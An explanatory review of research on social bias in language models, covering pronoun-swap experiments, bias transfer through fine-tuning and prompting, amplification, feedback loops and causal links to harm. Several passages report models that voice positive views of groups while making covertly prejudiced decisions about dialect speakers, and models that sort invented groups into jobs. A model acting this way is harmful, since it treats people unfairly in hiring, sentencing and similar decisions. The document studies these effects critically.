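*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of swapping gendered pronouns in training text depended on the occupation. The researchers worked with early stages of two OLMo 2 models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They identified occupations that a model stereotyped at a certain point in training and went back to the batch of text it had processed just before that point. In documents that mentioned those occupations, they swapped only the stereotyped pronouns, so "he" became "she" for a job associated with men, and the reverse for a job associated with women. They then repeated that stretch of training from the model's earlier state, three times with the altered text and three times with the original, because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

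Bias fell in both models and for both kinds of occupation. A general preference for "she" can't explain this, because the swap also worked in the other direction. The experiment changed only a short stretch of training, so it doesn't show how long the effect would last.

Some of the bias remained, and Nadkarni and colleagues stress that co-occurrence was not its only cause. They found the same with facts when they removed documents containing both words of a pair, such as "Paris" and "France", just before a model would normally learn the connection. The model learned fewer such facts but still did far better than a program that always guessed the most common answer. It may have learned the rest from earlier text, or from chains of documents that connect two words without ever using them together, and counting word pairs in one batch of text would miss both sources.

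## Whether corpus bias survives fine-tuning and post-training

Fine-tuning, post-training and prompting could each weaken the associations a model learned from its corpus, hide them or leave them unchanged. If the associations usually survive these steps, cleaning one popular corpus could improve many products; otherwise, each developer has to look for bias mainly in their own data.

### The bias transfer hypothesis

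Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, use the term "bias transfer hypothesis" mainly for the claim that stereotypes and other biased associations in a pre-trained model transfer to the systems developers fine-tune from it, where they can cause further harm. In what they call a weaker version, the pre-trained model at least mostly determines the downstream harm. Even this version is a strong claim, since it leaves the fine-tuning data only a minor role. Nearly all the evidence is compatible with a more modest claim, that pre-training leaves some trace in the finished system. Some of the disagreement between researchers comes from treating these claims as one.

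Testing any of them requires measuring both intrinsic and extrinsic bias. Intrinsic bias is bias in a model's representations or word probabilities, such as a higher probability for "she is a nurse" than for "he is a nurse". Extrinsic bias is bias in how a system performs a task, such as a classifier that recognises male surgeons more often than female ones. Researchers can check whether the two are correlated, or they can change the intrinsic bias and see whether the extrinsic bias changes too. Only the second approach gives good evidence that intrinsic bias causes extrinsic bias.

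### Altering a model before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues took the second approach with RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned on two datasets. The first had more than 400,000 online biographies, and the classifier had to choose each person's occupation from a list of 28. The researchers used a version without pronouns, so the classifier could detect gender only from other clues, such as the word "mother". The second was the set of Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had used to study toxicity.

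Before fine-tuning, the researchers applied a debiasing algorithm to the model's word embeddings at different strengths, and in other runs they added random noise to the embeddings. The most drastic change replaced all the pre-trained parameters with random ones, so the classifier learned only from the fine-tuning data.

The debiasing reduced intrinsic bias as intended, but the classifiers hardly changed. However strong the debiasing was, the classifier correctly identified surgeons described as "he" about 1.3 times as often as surgeons described as "she". Even without pre-training, the gender gaps across occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary pre-trained model, so the biographies alone were enough to produce almost the same pattern. With the comments, however, adding noise or skipping pre-training modestly reduced the typical bias, but not the largest biases, such as the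 one against the word "gay".

Intrinsic and extrinsic bias correlated in the unaltered model (0.43 for the biographies and 0.59 for the comments), but this doesn't establish transfer. The same stereotypes appear in both the pre-training text and the fine-tuning data, so each could cause one of the two biases separately. The researchers used a regression to distinguish these explanations. In the biographies, a 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's correct classifications. A cut in intrinsic bias as large as the one debiasing achieved for nurses went with a change of only 0.5%. The pre-trained model mattered more in the comments than in the biographies. A large increase in its negative associations with an identity term went with 3.7% more false positives, compared with 6.3% for a 10% increase in the share of the term's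 mentions that were toxic.

The fine-tuning data may explain most of the gap, but the gaps stayed almost the same when Steed and colleagues evened out the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation. Equal numbers do not change what the biographies say about men and women. The researchers also removed comments that mentioned identity terms, but even removing all of them reduced bias substantially only in models without pre-training. The pre-trained model classified the word "gay" by itself as toxic. The researchers suspect it learned this from how people use the word on the web.

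This is good evidence that some bias transfers, and it suggests why repairing only the pre-trained model or only the fine-tuning data fails. Both can be sources of the same association, so removing one changes little while the other remains. A few mentions of "gay" in the comments were enough to give a model without pre-training the same bias as a pre-trained one.

The debiasing algorithm and the noise altered only the word embeddings, so an intervention that changes more of the network might last longer. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tried such an intervention in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech, with a penalty for relying on identity terms such as "Muslim". They then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it on new examples from the same dataset without the penalty.

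The researchers tested the result with the kind of artificial sentences and total disparity score that Dixon and colleagues had used. The score was 17.7 when the earlier training had no penalty, 10.0 when it had one, and 4.8 when the penalty was applied directly in the final training. On real posts from the dataset, the earlier penalty reduced the disparity only from 37.4 to 34.3, about as much as results varied between runs. Mitigation can therefore survive fine-tuning, but some of its effect is lost even when both stages use the same kind of data. Jin and colleagues also report benefits when the later dataset or task was different, though results were less stable when they tried to reduce several biases at once.

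### Whether an intrinsic score predicts a system's behaviour

Debiasing a model upstream is attractive partly because intrinsic bias is easy to measure. About a third of the papers in Blodgett and colleagues' survey were about word embeddings, and many relied on the assumption that less biased embeddings would lead to fairer applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no research confirming this assumption when they wrote *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020).

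To test this, the researchers created embeddings with different amounts of bias, either by removing some stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text or by moving words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart after training. They measured each embedding with Caliskan and colleagues' association test, then used it in a system that either detected hate speech or worked out whom a pronoun referred to. The experiments covered hundreds of models in English and Spanish.

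The association score correlated moderately well with bias in the application in a few conditions. In most conditions, the researchers found no correlation or a negative one. They recommend that developers measure bias in the application itself.

The Spanish experiments also showed a problem with translated tests. An existing Spanish version of the test kept names such as "Amy", which are uncommon in Spanish-speaking communities and sound upper-class. Its words for both science and art were nearly all grammatically feminine, and words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar embeddings anyway. The team had to write new word lists.

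Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the English tests had a mismatch too. One of the standard word lists measures whether embeddings link men with mathematics and women with the arts, but the pronoun task depends on stereotypes about jobs. They took new word lists from the task datasets themselves, made 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias and repeated the comparison. These are the ranges of correlations between the association test and bias in each task:

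| Bias in the application | Words taken from the task | Standard word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution, by gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech detection, by gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech detection, by dialect | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

When the words matched, the score predicted bias in pronoun resolution very well. The researchers had deliberately altered the embeddings, so this is also fairly good evidence that associations between jobs and genders caused the system's errors. Matching the words did not help with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word does not necessarily make a tweet hate speech, whereas pronoun resolution depends directly on which job a system links with "he" or "she".

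Even for pronouns, a good association score does not guarantee unbiased results. Embeddings with a score of zero still produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1 (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

### Models that developers only prompt

In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, most of them at Apple, warn that developers could misread the earlier findings as proof that bias in a pre-trained model does not matter. Many developers now adapt a model only by prompting it, without any new training that could overwrite what it has learned.

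The researchers tested four models (Falcon, Mistral and two sizes of Llama 3) on the WinoBias sentences, each of which contains two occupations and a pronoun. For the intrinsic measure, they checked which occupation the model gave a higher probability as the continuation of the text. For the extrinsic measure, they posed the same problem as a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples. The bias score for both measures was how much more often the model chose an occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

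Across 40 occupations, the intrinsic and prompted biases correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. In a separate question-answering test, the lowest correlations were 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. Earlier tuning changed the pattern little. In Mistral, the intrinsic biases before and after instruction tuning correlated at 0.99, although the average bias fell from 41% to 34%.

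The high correlations are less surprising than they look. The parameters are the same on both sides, and so are the sentences and the bias score, so the comparison is close to giving one model the same test in two formats. Sivakumar and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about causes. But the study does refute the idea that a developer who only prompts a model can ignore its existing biases. (The published results for Mistral without worked examples are identical to those for the smaller Llama in every column, which is probably a copying error.)

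Prompts can reduce the bias, though not reliably. One method was to ask the question with neutral placeholders in place of the gendered terms, then ask it again with the original terms. This cut the smaller Llama's average bias from about 28% to 6% and the correlation to 0.69, but in the other three models the correlation stayed at 0.88 or above. Another method was to state a reversed stereotype before the question, for example that most flutists are men and most drummers are women. This reduced the smaller Llama's average bias to 9% and turned the correlation negative, so some of the remaining bias ran in the opposite direction. A general instruction to avoid bias had little effect.

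### How early bias appears, and how little later stages change it

If prompting preserves a model's biases, it matters when the model acquires them. Yahia and colleagues tracked this by testing more than 780 checkpoints, copies of models saved during training. They used a revised version of CrowS-Pairs and a similar benchmark, StereoSet, on which a score above 50% means a model favours stereotyped sentences.

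In the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, bias rose most steeply within the first 130,000 training steps, or 6.8% of pre-training. In a more detailed record of this model's early training, its CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46% before training to 56% after 10,000 steps and 58% after 20,000. The model's general language ability improved over the same period, which fits the explanation that it learns stereotypes as part of learning which words occur together. Bias scores then stayed largely stable through the rest of pre-training and through post-training, with small shifts for some kinds of bias.

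The researchers also examined the internal activity of three small models, from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families, before and after post-training. They disrupted the word for a social group in a sentence, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored parts of the model's internal activity one at a time to see which brought the preference back. Activity copied from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as that model's own activity did. Post-training changed the strength of the preferences only modestly and in no consistent direction. For example, stereotyped preferences about professions grew by 14% in OLMo and 10% in Qwen but shrank by 9% in Llama.

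Changing the pre-training data had mixed effects. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their data. Leaving Reddit out of the Dolma corpus brought gender scores closer to the ideal of 50% on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. Mixing two corpora also changed scores unevenly. A model trained on a mixture with 75% from one corpus scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than models trained on either corpus alone (61.0% and 61.9%). Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

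Chance could explain many of these differences. The team compared ten smaller models that differed only in their random starting point and data order. The standard deviation of their overall scores was 1.2 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet, so two such models would differ by about 1.4 and 0.9 points on average. A change of 3.7 points is probably real, but one of 1.9 may not be. Scores for single categories vary even more. The ten models differed by up to 19 points on physical appearance, a category with only 72 sentence pairs, so the difference amounts to 14 pairs.

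Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They followed existing post-training methods and did not test one designed to remove stereotypes, and none of their changes to the pre-training data reliably reduced bias. Direct edits to gendered words, like those by Biderman and colleagues, have worked better than changing the mix of sources. The benchmarks also measure which sentence a model finds more probable, which may differ from what an assistant says to a user. They also tried a question-answering test, but the smaller models tended to choose the same answer letter whatever the question, which can make a biased model look neutral.

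In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used an experiment to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OLMo and T5, the model trained on C4, using both each model's own instruction data and the other's. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as changing a decision when the same facts are described differently. Only a few, such as stereotyping, concern social groups.

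Models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping the models by pre-training scored 0.10 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.03. Pre-training had more influence, but neither grouping fits well. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in corpus, so the corpus may not explain all of the difference between them. Results were similar for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

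### What post-training changed in OLMo 3

A model's scores on stereotype benchmarks can stay stable even when what it writes changes a lot. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked four successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 for stories about people in 15 occupations. When the prompt didn't state the person's gender, they used another model to identify it from the story.

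Each stage of post-training made female characters more common. The odds that a character was female were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training, and 3.14 times after a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Odds are the chance of a woman divided by the chance of a man, so the effect on the percentage of women depends on the starting percentage. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise a 50% share to 76% and a 5% share to 14%.

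The occupational stereotypes persisted. Across all versions, the odds of being a woman were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter as for an artist. Except in the most male-dominated jobs, women were more common in the stories than in the US workforce, and the gap widened with each stage. Thaler and colleagues also found that in an earlier OLMo model, women became more common overall but remained scarce in traditionally male jobs.

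There is strong evidence that post-training made women more common, but weaker evidence that each stage added to the effect, because the margins of error for the three stages overlap. The base model could only continue a text, not follow an instruction, so it received a differently worded prompt, which may account for part of the first increase. The statistical model assumes that post-training multiplied the odds by the same amount for every occupation, so the figure of 3.14 doesn't show whether the stereotypes became somewhat weaker or stronger.

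The example answers used in post-training do not explain the shift. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male words, and most of their mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. A developer who checked the answers for gender balance would not have predicted the shift.

Post-training also affected the stories in which the prompt stated the person's gender. In the base model, stories about women were more varied in content than stories about men. Stories about men became considerably more varied at every stage of post-training. Stories about women became slightly more varied after the first stage, but after the later stages they were no more varied than the base model's. Adding more women to a model's output does not ensure that it portrays them as fully as men.

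### Prejudice that a model does not state

Post-training can also teach a model to avoid stating a prejudice that still affects its answers. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models text in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about its writers. The models associated African American English with strongly negative traits. When asked directly about Black people, they gave much more positive answers.

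Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models to make hypothetical decisions about people based only on how they spoke. The models were more likely to give speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. Training on human preferences widened the gap between the models' positive stated views and their negative covert ones. A developer who tested the models only with direct questions about race would have concluded that the training had worked. Gadhia and colleagues cite the study as part of the evidence that post-training changes how a model expresses bias without removing the associations behind it.

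More recent models can have strong hidden associations that barely affect their decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, with Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the country's elite. The models had to divide 100 points among possible schools or universities for a person with a given surname. Seven of the eight gave significantly more points to high-status options for elite surnames than for common ones, and Gemini's gap was 62 points.

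When the prompt allowed the answer that a surname was not enough information, four of the models always gave it, although three of those four had shown a clear association when forced to answer. As in the dialect study, a model's refusal to state a stereotype is poor evidence that it has not learned the stereotype.

The models then scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate's record appeared with an elite surname, a common one or none. In five models, the difference in scores between elite and common surnames was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, which the study had defined in advance as negligible. The results for the other three were less certain but showed no consistent advantage for elite surnames. Models with stronger associations did not clearly favour elite candidates more (correlation 0.20).

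That correlation is weak evidence either way, because with only eight models it would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The small effects on decisions are more informative. They may differ from Hofmann and colleagues' results because the candidates' records contained relevant qualifications, whereas the models in the dialect study could judge only how a person wrote. The difference could also arise because the signal was surnames rather than dialect, or because the models were newer. If the qualifications explain it, an employer who uses a model to compare detailed applications may face less risk than one who asks it for a first impression. Testing this explanation would require varying the evidence about candidates while keeping the model and the signal the same.

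### Why the answers differ

The method of adaptation matters because it determines how much of the model can change. Prompting changes no parameters. In Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' experiments, the embeddings stayed fixed while the rest of the system learned its task, so training could not weaken the associations in them. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on hundreds of thousands of biographies, which gave it enough data to learn the stereotypes in that dataset. Bias from the original corpus is likely to matter more when a developer has little task data, or when the data rarely mention the group the bias is about.

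Researchers also measure different things when they ask whether bias has survived. Suppose a model's biases for four occupations are −40, −20, 30 and 50 points before adaptation, and −4, −2, 3 and 5 afterwards. The correlation between the two sets is exactly 1, although each bias has shrunk by nine-tenths. A high correlation shows that a model is still biased about the same occupations in the same direction, but not that the biases are still as large. Results for the two Llama models that Sivakumar and colleagues tested show how much a conclusion based on correlation can differ from one based on the size of the bias. The table gives the models' average bias with and without a multiple-choice prompt. In the ambiguous sentences, the pronoun could refer to either occupation.

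| Sentences and setting | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, no prompt | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Ambiguous, prompted | 48.7% | 17.1% |
| Clear, no prompt | 27.7% | 5.6% |
| Clear, prompted | 7.3% | 2.7% |

The correlation between intrinsic and prompted bias was at least 0.94 in both models. But prompting more than halved the larger model's bias on ambiguous sentences and did not reduce the smaller model's. On clear sentences, where grammar or context determines the answer, both models were much less biased when prompted. So a developer's choice of test sentences could make the same model look heavily biased or nearly fair.

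The larger model was less biased in every row, which suggests that size helps, but two models are not enough to establish a trend. Sivakumar and colleagues propose that models with better reasoning respond better to debiasing prompts. Their results are mixed, since the placeholder method worked better on the smaller Llama than on the larger one. RoBERTa is far smaller than either, and Yahia and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion parameters. Developers of the largest commercial models usually do not release the corpus or the models from earlier stages of training, so researchers can test the finished product but cannot compare it with either.

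## Biases that the dataset does not explain

A model's bias can match the skew in its training data (inheritance), exceed it (amplification) or be absent from the data (new bias). Each case needs a different remedy, and nobody can tell which case applies by looking only at the finished model.

### How to tell the cases apart

To test whether a model inherited a bias from its data, researchers measure the bias in both and check whether the measurements agree. One match could be chance, so they need many. Yahia and colleagues compared models' stereotyped preferences with word co-occurrence in the models' corpora across the sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. They found no correlation before training and a consistent one from step 2,000 onwards. Changing the data and retraining, as Biderman and colleagues did with pronouns, is a stronger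 test because it can show that the data caused the bias.

A model amplifies a bias when its output is more skewed than its training data, with both measured by the same counting rule and on comparable inputs. If women appear more often in the test photos than in the training photos, a model that mentions women more often than its training data does is not necessarily amplifying the bias.

A test for new bias must rule out the data as the source, and the simplest way to do that is to invent the groups being compared. If a model still favours some of them, and favours different ones each time the experiment restarts, the preference probably arose during the experiment.

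Some biases are hard to classify. In *Auditing Large Language Models for Race & Gender Disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates in a hiring audit. They suspect post-training but did not establish the cause. The rise in female characters in OLMo 3's stories is also unexplained. A model may also copy a bias from text that only describes it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) report that ChatGPT-4o and Qwen followed the crowd in economic choices even when the crowd's behaviour was clearly no evidence of what people preferred. They warn that scientific papers about a bias could teach models to show it.

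### How a 67% majority becomes 100%

The best-known early measurement of amplification comes from software that describes photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to name the activity in a picture and the person doing it. Their bias score for an activity o and a gender g is that gender's share of the people doing the activity:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

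Here c is the number of images, and the sum is over both genders. Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the training images but 84% in the model's descriptions of new images, an amplification of 17 percentage points.

Training for accuracy can produce this effect without any prejudice in the software. Suppose that 100 photos show people cooking, 67 of them women, and that all the photos are too blurred to reveal the person's gender. A classifier could guess in several ways:

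- Always "woman": 67% correct
- "Woman" at random 67% of the time: 0.67 × 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.33 = 56% correct
- Always "man": 33% correct

When a photo is unclear, the classifier that maximises accuracy always predicts "woman", so a 67% share of women in the data becomes a 100% share in its predictions for those photos. If half the photos were clear and the classifier got those right, it would predict "woman" for 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 100% = 83.5% of all photos. This is close to Zhao and colleagues' 84%, although the match doesn't prove that their model worked this way.

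Cooking was an extreme case. Amplification averaged 5 points across all activities and 7 points across those in which one gender made up at least 70% of the people. Only 46% of activities showed any amplification.

Text generators face a similar choice. A model that has learned to expect "she" 67% of the time will write "she" 67% of the time if the software picks words at random according to the model's probabilities. If the software always picks the likeliest word, the figure is 100%. Developers can also choose something in between with a setting called temperature, T, which changes a probability p (when there are two options) to

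p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a temperature of 0.5, a 67% skew becomes 80%. The same data and parameters can therefore produce a skew of 67%, 80% or 100%, depending on a setting the developer chooses after training.

### Hooker's argument that design matters too

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* that a model's design, as well as its dataset, affects who is harmed. Developers usually train a model to minimise its average error, and mistakes about a rare group hardly change the average. If a group supplies 2% of the examples and its error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, which a developer might accept in exchange for a cheaper model.

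According to Hooker, choices about training length and privacy techniques can affect accuracy for underrepresented groups. Models often learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping training early can reduce accuracy most for small groups. Privacy techniques limit how much a model learns from any single example, which has a greater effect on groups with few examples.

Another such choice is compression, which reduces a model's capacity by removing parameters or storing them less precisely. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) found that widely used compression methods amplified bias, even though they usually preserve overall accuracy well. The study used image models, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in language models.

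Hooker also doubts that developers can rely on repairing the data. To rebalance a dataset, they must know in advance which attribute causes the problem and have complete labels for that attribute and for everything that could stand in for it. This is especially hard with language corpora, since the builders of C4, for example, generally could not see who had written a page.

### The case for putting data first

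People who see data as the main source of bias can reply that all these design choices may determine how much a skew grows, but the skew itself comes from the data. Compression and early stopping do the most damage to groups that are rare in the data. In the blurred-photo example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of men and women would not be skewed toward "woman".

An experiment in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence that data matters. About 400 machine-learning engineers each built a program to predict people's mathematics scores from details on a job application. The researchers randomly gave some engineers training data with realistic gaps in whom it covered, and others data without those gaps. Two further groups received the data with gaps and a reminder about bias, and one of these also got technical guidance on correcting the gaps.

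Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. The reminder made predictions more accurate but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical guidance did reduce bias, but most did not follow the guidance. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs.

This experiment is good evidence against blaming biased programmers alone, but it doesn't refute Hooker. It did not vary compression or the training objective, and it used survey data instead of text. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it, rather than directly from the data.

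Balancing a dataset may also be impossible or ineffective. If 1% of a corpus is in one dialect, developers can raise that dialect's share to half only by finding much more text in it, repeating what they have or discarding nearly everything else. When Steed and colleagues equalized the numbers of men's and women's biographies within each occupation, the gender gaps in their classifier hardly changed.

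Biased data can produce the opposite bias, as *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows with an economic model. Suppose police officers search members of one group on weak suspicion and find contraband in 10% of those searches. They search everyone else only on strong suspicion and find it in 30%. A program trained on these results would predict that members of the first group are less likely to carry contraband, and would recommend searching them less. The more biased the officers are, the more the program favours the group they discriminate against, because the data only include people the officers chose to search. A program trained to imitate the officers' decisions would copy their bias instead.

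Some of the argument over whether bias comes from data or design is about blame. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper, treats the origin of a bias and responsibility for it as separate questions. Even if a bias came entirely from a dataset, the developer who chose that dataset could still be responsible.

### Models that sorted invented groups

The best evidence that models can develop a new bias comes from an experiment at Princeton and the University of Chicago. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to act as hiring consultants in a fictional city whose residents belonged to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki.

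In each of 40 rounds, a model was given a vacancy and chose among four applicants, one from each group. It was then told whether that applicant had succeeded and earned a point if so. The 20 jobs fell into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the models were not told this. The researchers ran the game 30 times for each model and type of prompt, and compared the results with those of 200 people who had played it in an earlier study.

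The stratification score, s, is 0 if every group is spread evenly across the four job types and 2 if every group does only one type. The last column below converts s into 2^(2 − s), the number of job types that would give the same score if each group were spread evenly across that many.

| Who chose | Stratification score | Equivalent job types per group |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 3.4 |
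| People | 0.84 | 2.2 |
| Seven leading models, average | 1.39 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 1.1 |

Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs. People also sorted the groups, but much less strongly than the leading models did.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration. If a Tufa doctor succeeds, which happens nine times in ten, a model tends to choose a Tufa for the next such job and so gets no evidence that the other groups are equally good. This strategy loses no points when all applicants are equally likely to succeed, so nothing in the task discouraged it.

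The groups usually ended up in different jobs in different runs. The researchers' measure of this variation averaged 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people, which is good evidence that most of the sorting did not come from associations in the training data. The evidence is weaker for Claude Sonnet 4, which scored only 0.30 when it answered directly. A model that confined each group to one randomly chosen job type would score about 0.75, so Claude must often have given a group the same jobs across runs. The researchers report no prior link between the names and the jobs, but a habit such as favouring the first group in the list could contribute to this repetition.

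Newer and larger models sorted the groups more than their predecessors did. They also tended to score better on BBQ, a standard test of stereotyping in single answers, so a good score on that test may not show that a model will be unbiased over a long series of decisions. The newest models in the experiment date from 2025, so its figures may not hold for current models.

In another version of the game, each group really was best at one type of job, with success rates ranging from 75% to 90%. After 40 rounds, two models identified the best group only 26% of the time, barely better than chance, and playing 80 rounds did not help. Wu and colleagues blame early impressions, but this result is weak evidence for that. Even a player who explored evenly for 80 rounds would see only about five results for each group in each job type, too few to tell a 90% success rate from 85%.

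Relevant information about the candidates reduced the sorting. When the models placed refugees in cities, adding each person's age and education lowered the average stratification score by 0.70, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. This fits the earlier suggestion that models rely less on group signals when given real qualifications.

### How generated text can strengthen a skew

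People publish text written by models, and some of it enters the corpora used to train later models, so even modest amplification can build up. In the example with a temperature of 0.5, the first model learns a 67% skew and writes with an 80% skew. A second model trained only on the first model's text would write with a 94% skew, and a third trained only on the second's text would write with a skew of more than 99%.

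Human text limits this growth. If human text with the original 67% skew makes up half of each generation's training data, the skew in the combined data levels off at about 81%. These figures are calculated rather than measured. In an early experiment with logical expressions, reported in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) found that fresh data slowed the loss of diversity but did not stop it.

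Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested how training a model repeatedly on its own output affects gender bias. They trained a small Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on those, repeating the process for five rounds. In one version the model continued the openings of real biographies, and in the other it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples.

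The gender gap below summarises the differences in how often the model recognised men's and women's professions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Round | Gender gap, continued openings | MMLU, continued openings | Gender gap, whole biographies | MMLU, whole biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
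| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

With continued openings, the model became more biased along existing stereotypes, increasingly favouring women when recognising nurses and men when recognising professors. With whole biographies, the gender gap grew at first but had almost returned to its starting level by the fifth round, when the model did no better than guessing on MMLU.

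Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the model's general ability deteriorates. The first round supports this, since the gap widened while MMLU hardly changed. They also say that falling perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, made the model seem to be improving. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so the fall may only mean that the generated biographies were easier to predict.

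Runs that restarted each round of training from the same starting model, instead of continuing with the latest one, give better evidence. The gap still ended at 17.9 and 18.9 in the two versions, and MMLU scores fell less. But training on the human biographies had itself raised the gap from 10.3 to 13.2, so generated text was not the only cause of growth. CrowS-Pairs scores showed no lasting increase with continued openings.

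Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* reports a similar effect for politics. GPT-2 leaned further to the right with each round of training on news text it had generated, and none of the three remedies tested stopped this. GPT-2 and the Qwen model are both very small by current standards, and commercial developers filter and mix their data in ways that these experiments did not reproduce. The evidence shows that the loop can strengthen a bias, but not how much it has done so in any product.

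Users' behaviour can create another feedback loop. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, point out that a group may send fewer queries to a model that serves it badly. A developer who trains the next model on users' queries would then have less data about the people the current model serves worst.

### What better data can and cannot fix

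Developers can reduce inherited bias by improving the data, if they can identify the skew. This can also reduce amplification, because a smaller skew gives the model less to exaggerate. But Yahia and colleagues found that bias varied even among ten existing models that had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, so developers need to test the finished model too. Inspecting the data may also not be enough, because a model can pass on traits to another model trained on text it generated, even when that text looks clean.

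Developers can also correct a skew without changing the data. Zhao and colleagues adjusted their model's image descriptions as a group, keeping the gender ratio for each activity close to the ratio in the training images. On the test images, average amplification fell from 4.2 to 2.5 points, while accuracy fell only from 24.14% to 24.01%. With this target, the method could at best return cooking to 67% women, but a developer who considers that unfair can choose a different ratio.

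Cleaning the training data would not remove a bias that first appears while a model is making decisions. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, changing the models' goal by adding a bonus for hiring from different groups brought nearly every model's stratification score below the level of random assignment. The instruction "Try to be fair in your decisions" had a smaller and less consistent effect. If groups do differ in their chances of success, for example because they have had unequal access to education, the bonus can lead to fewer successful hires, and the employer has to weigh that loss against the benefit of variety.

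## Harms traced to biased language resources

A dataset can be biased, and a system can treat people badly, without the first having caused the second. To blame a dataset for a harm, an investigator has to establish five links:

- The resource contains the bias.
- The system used that resource.
- The system's output shows the same bias.
- The output left somebody worse off.
- Other causes, such as a developer's rule or a manager's decision, do not explain the result.

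A case that depends on five links can be doubtful even when each link looks convincing. If each link independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

An allocational harm requires that someone has lost something, such as a job. A representational harm, such as a racial insult, requires no further loss, but the insult must reach people outside a laboratory.

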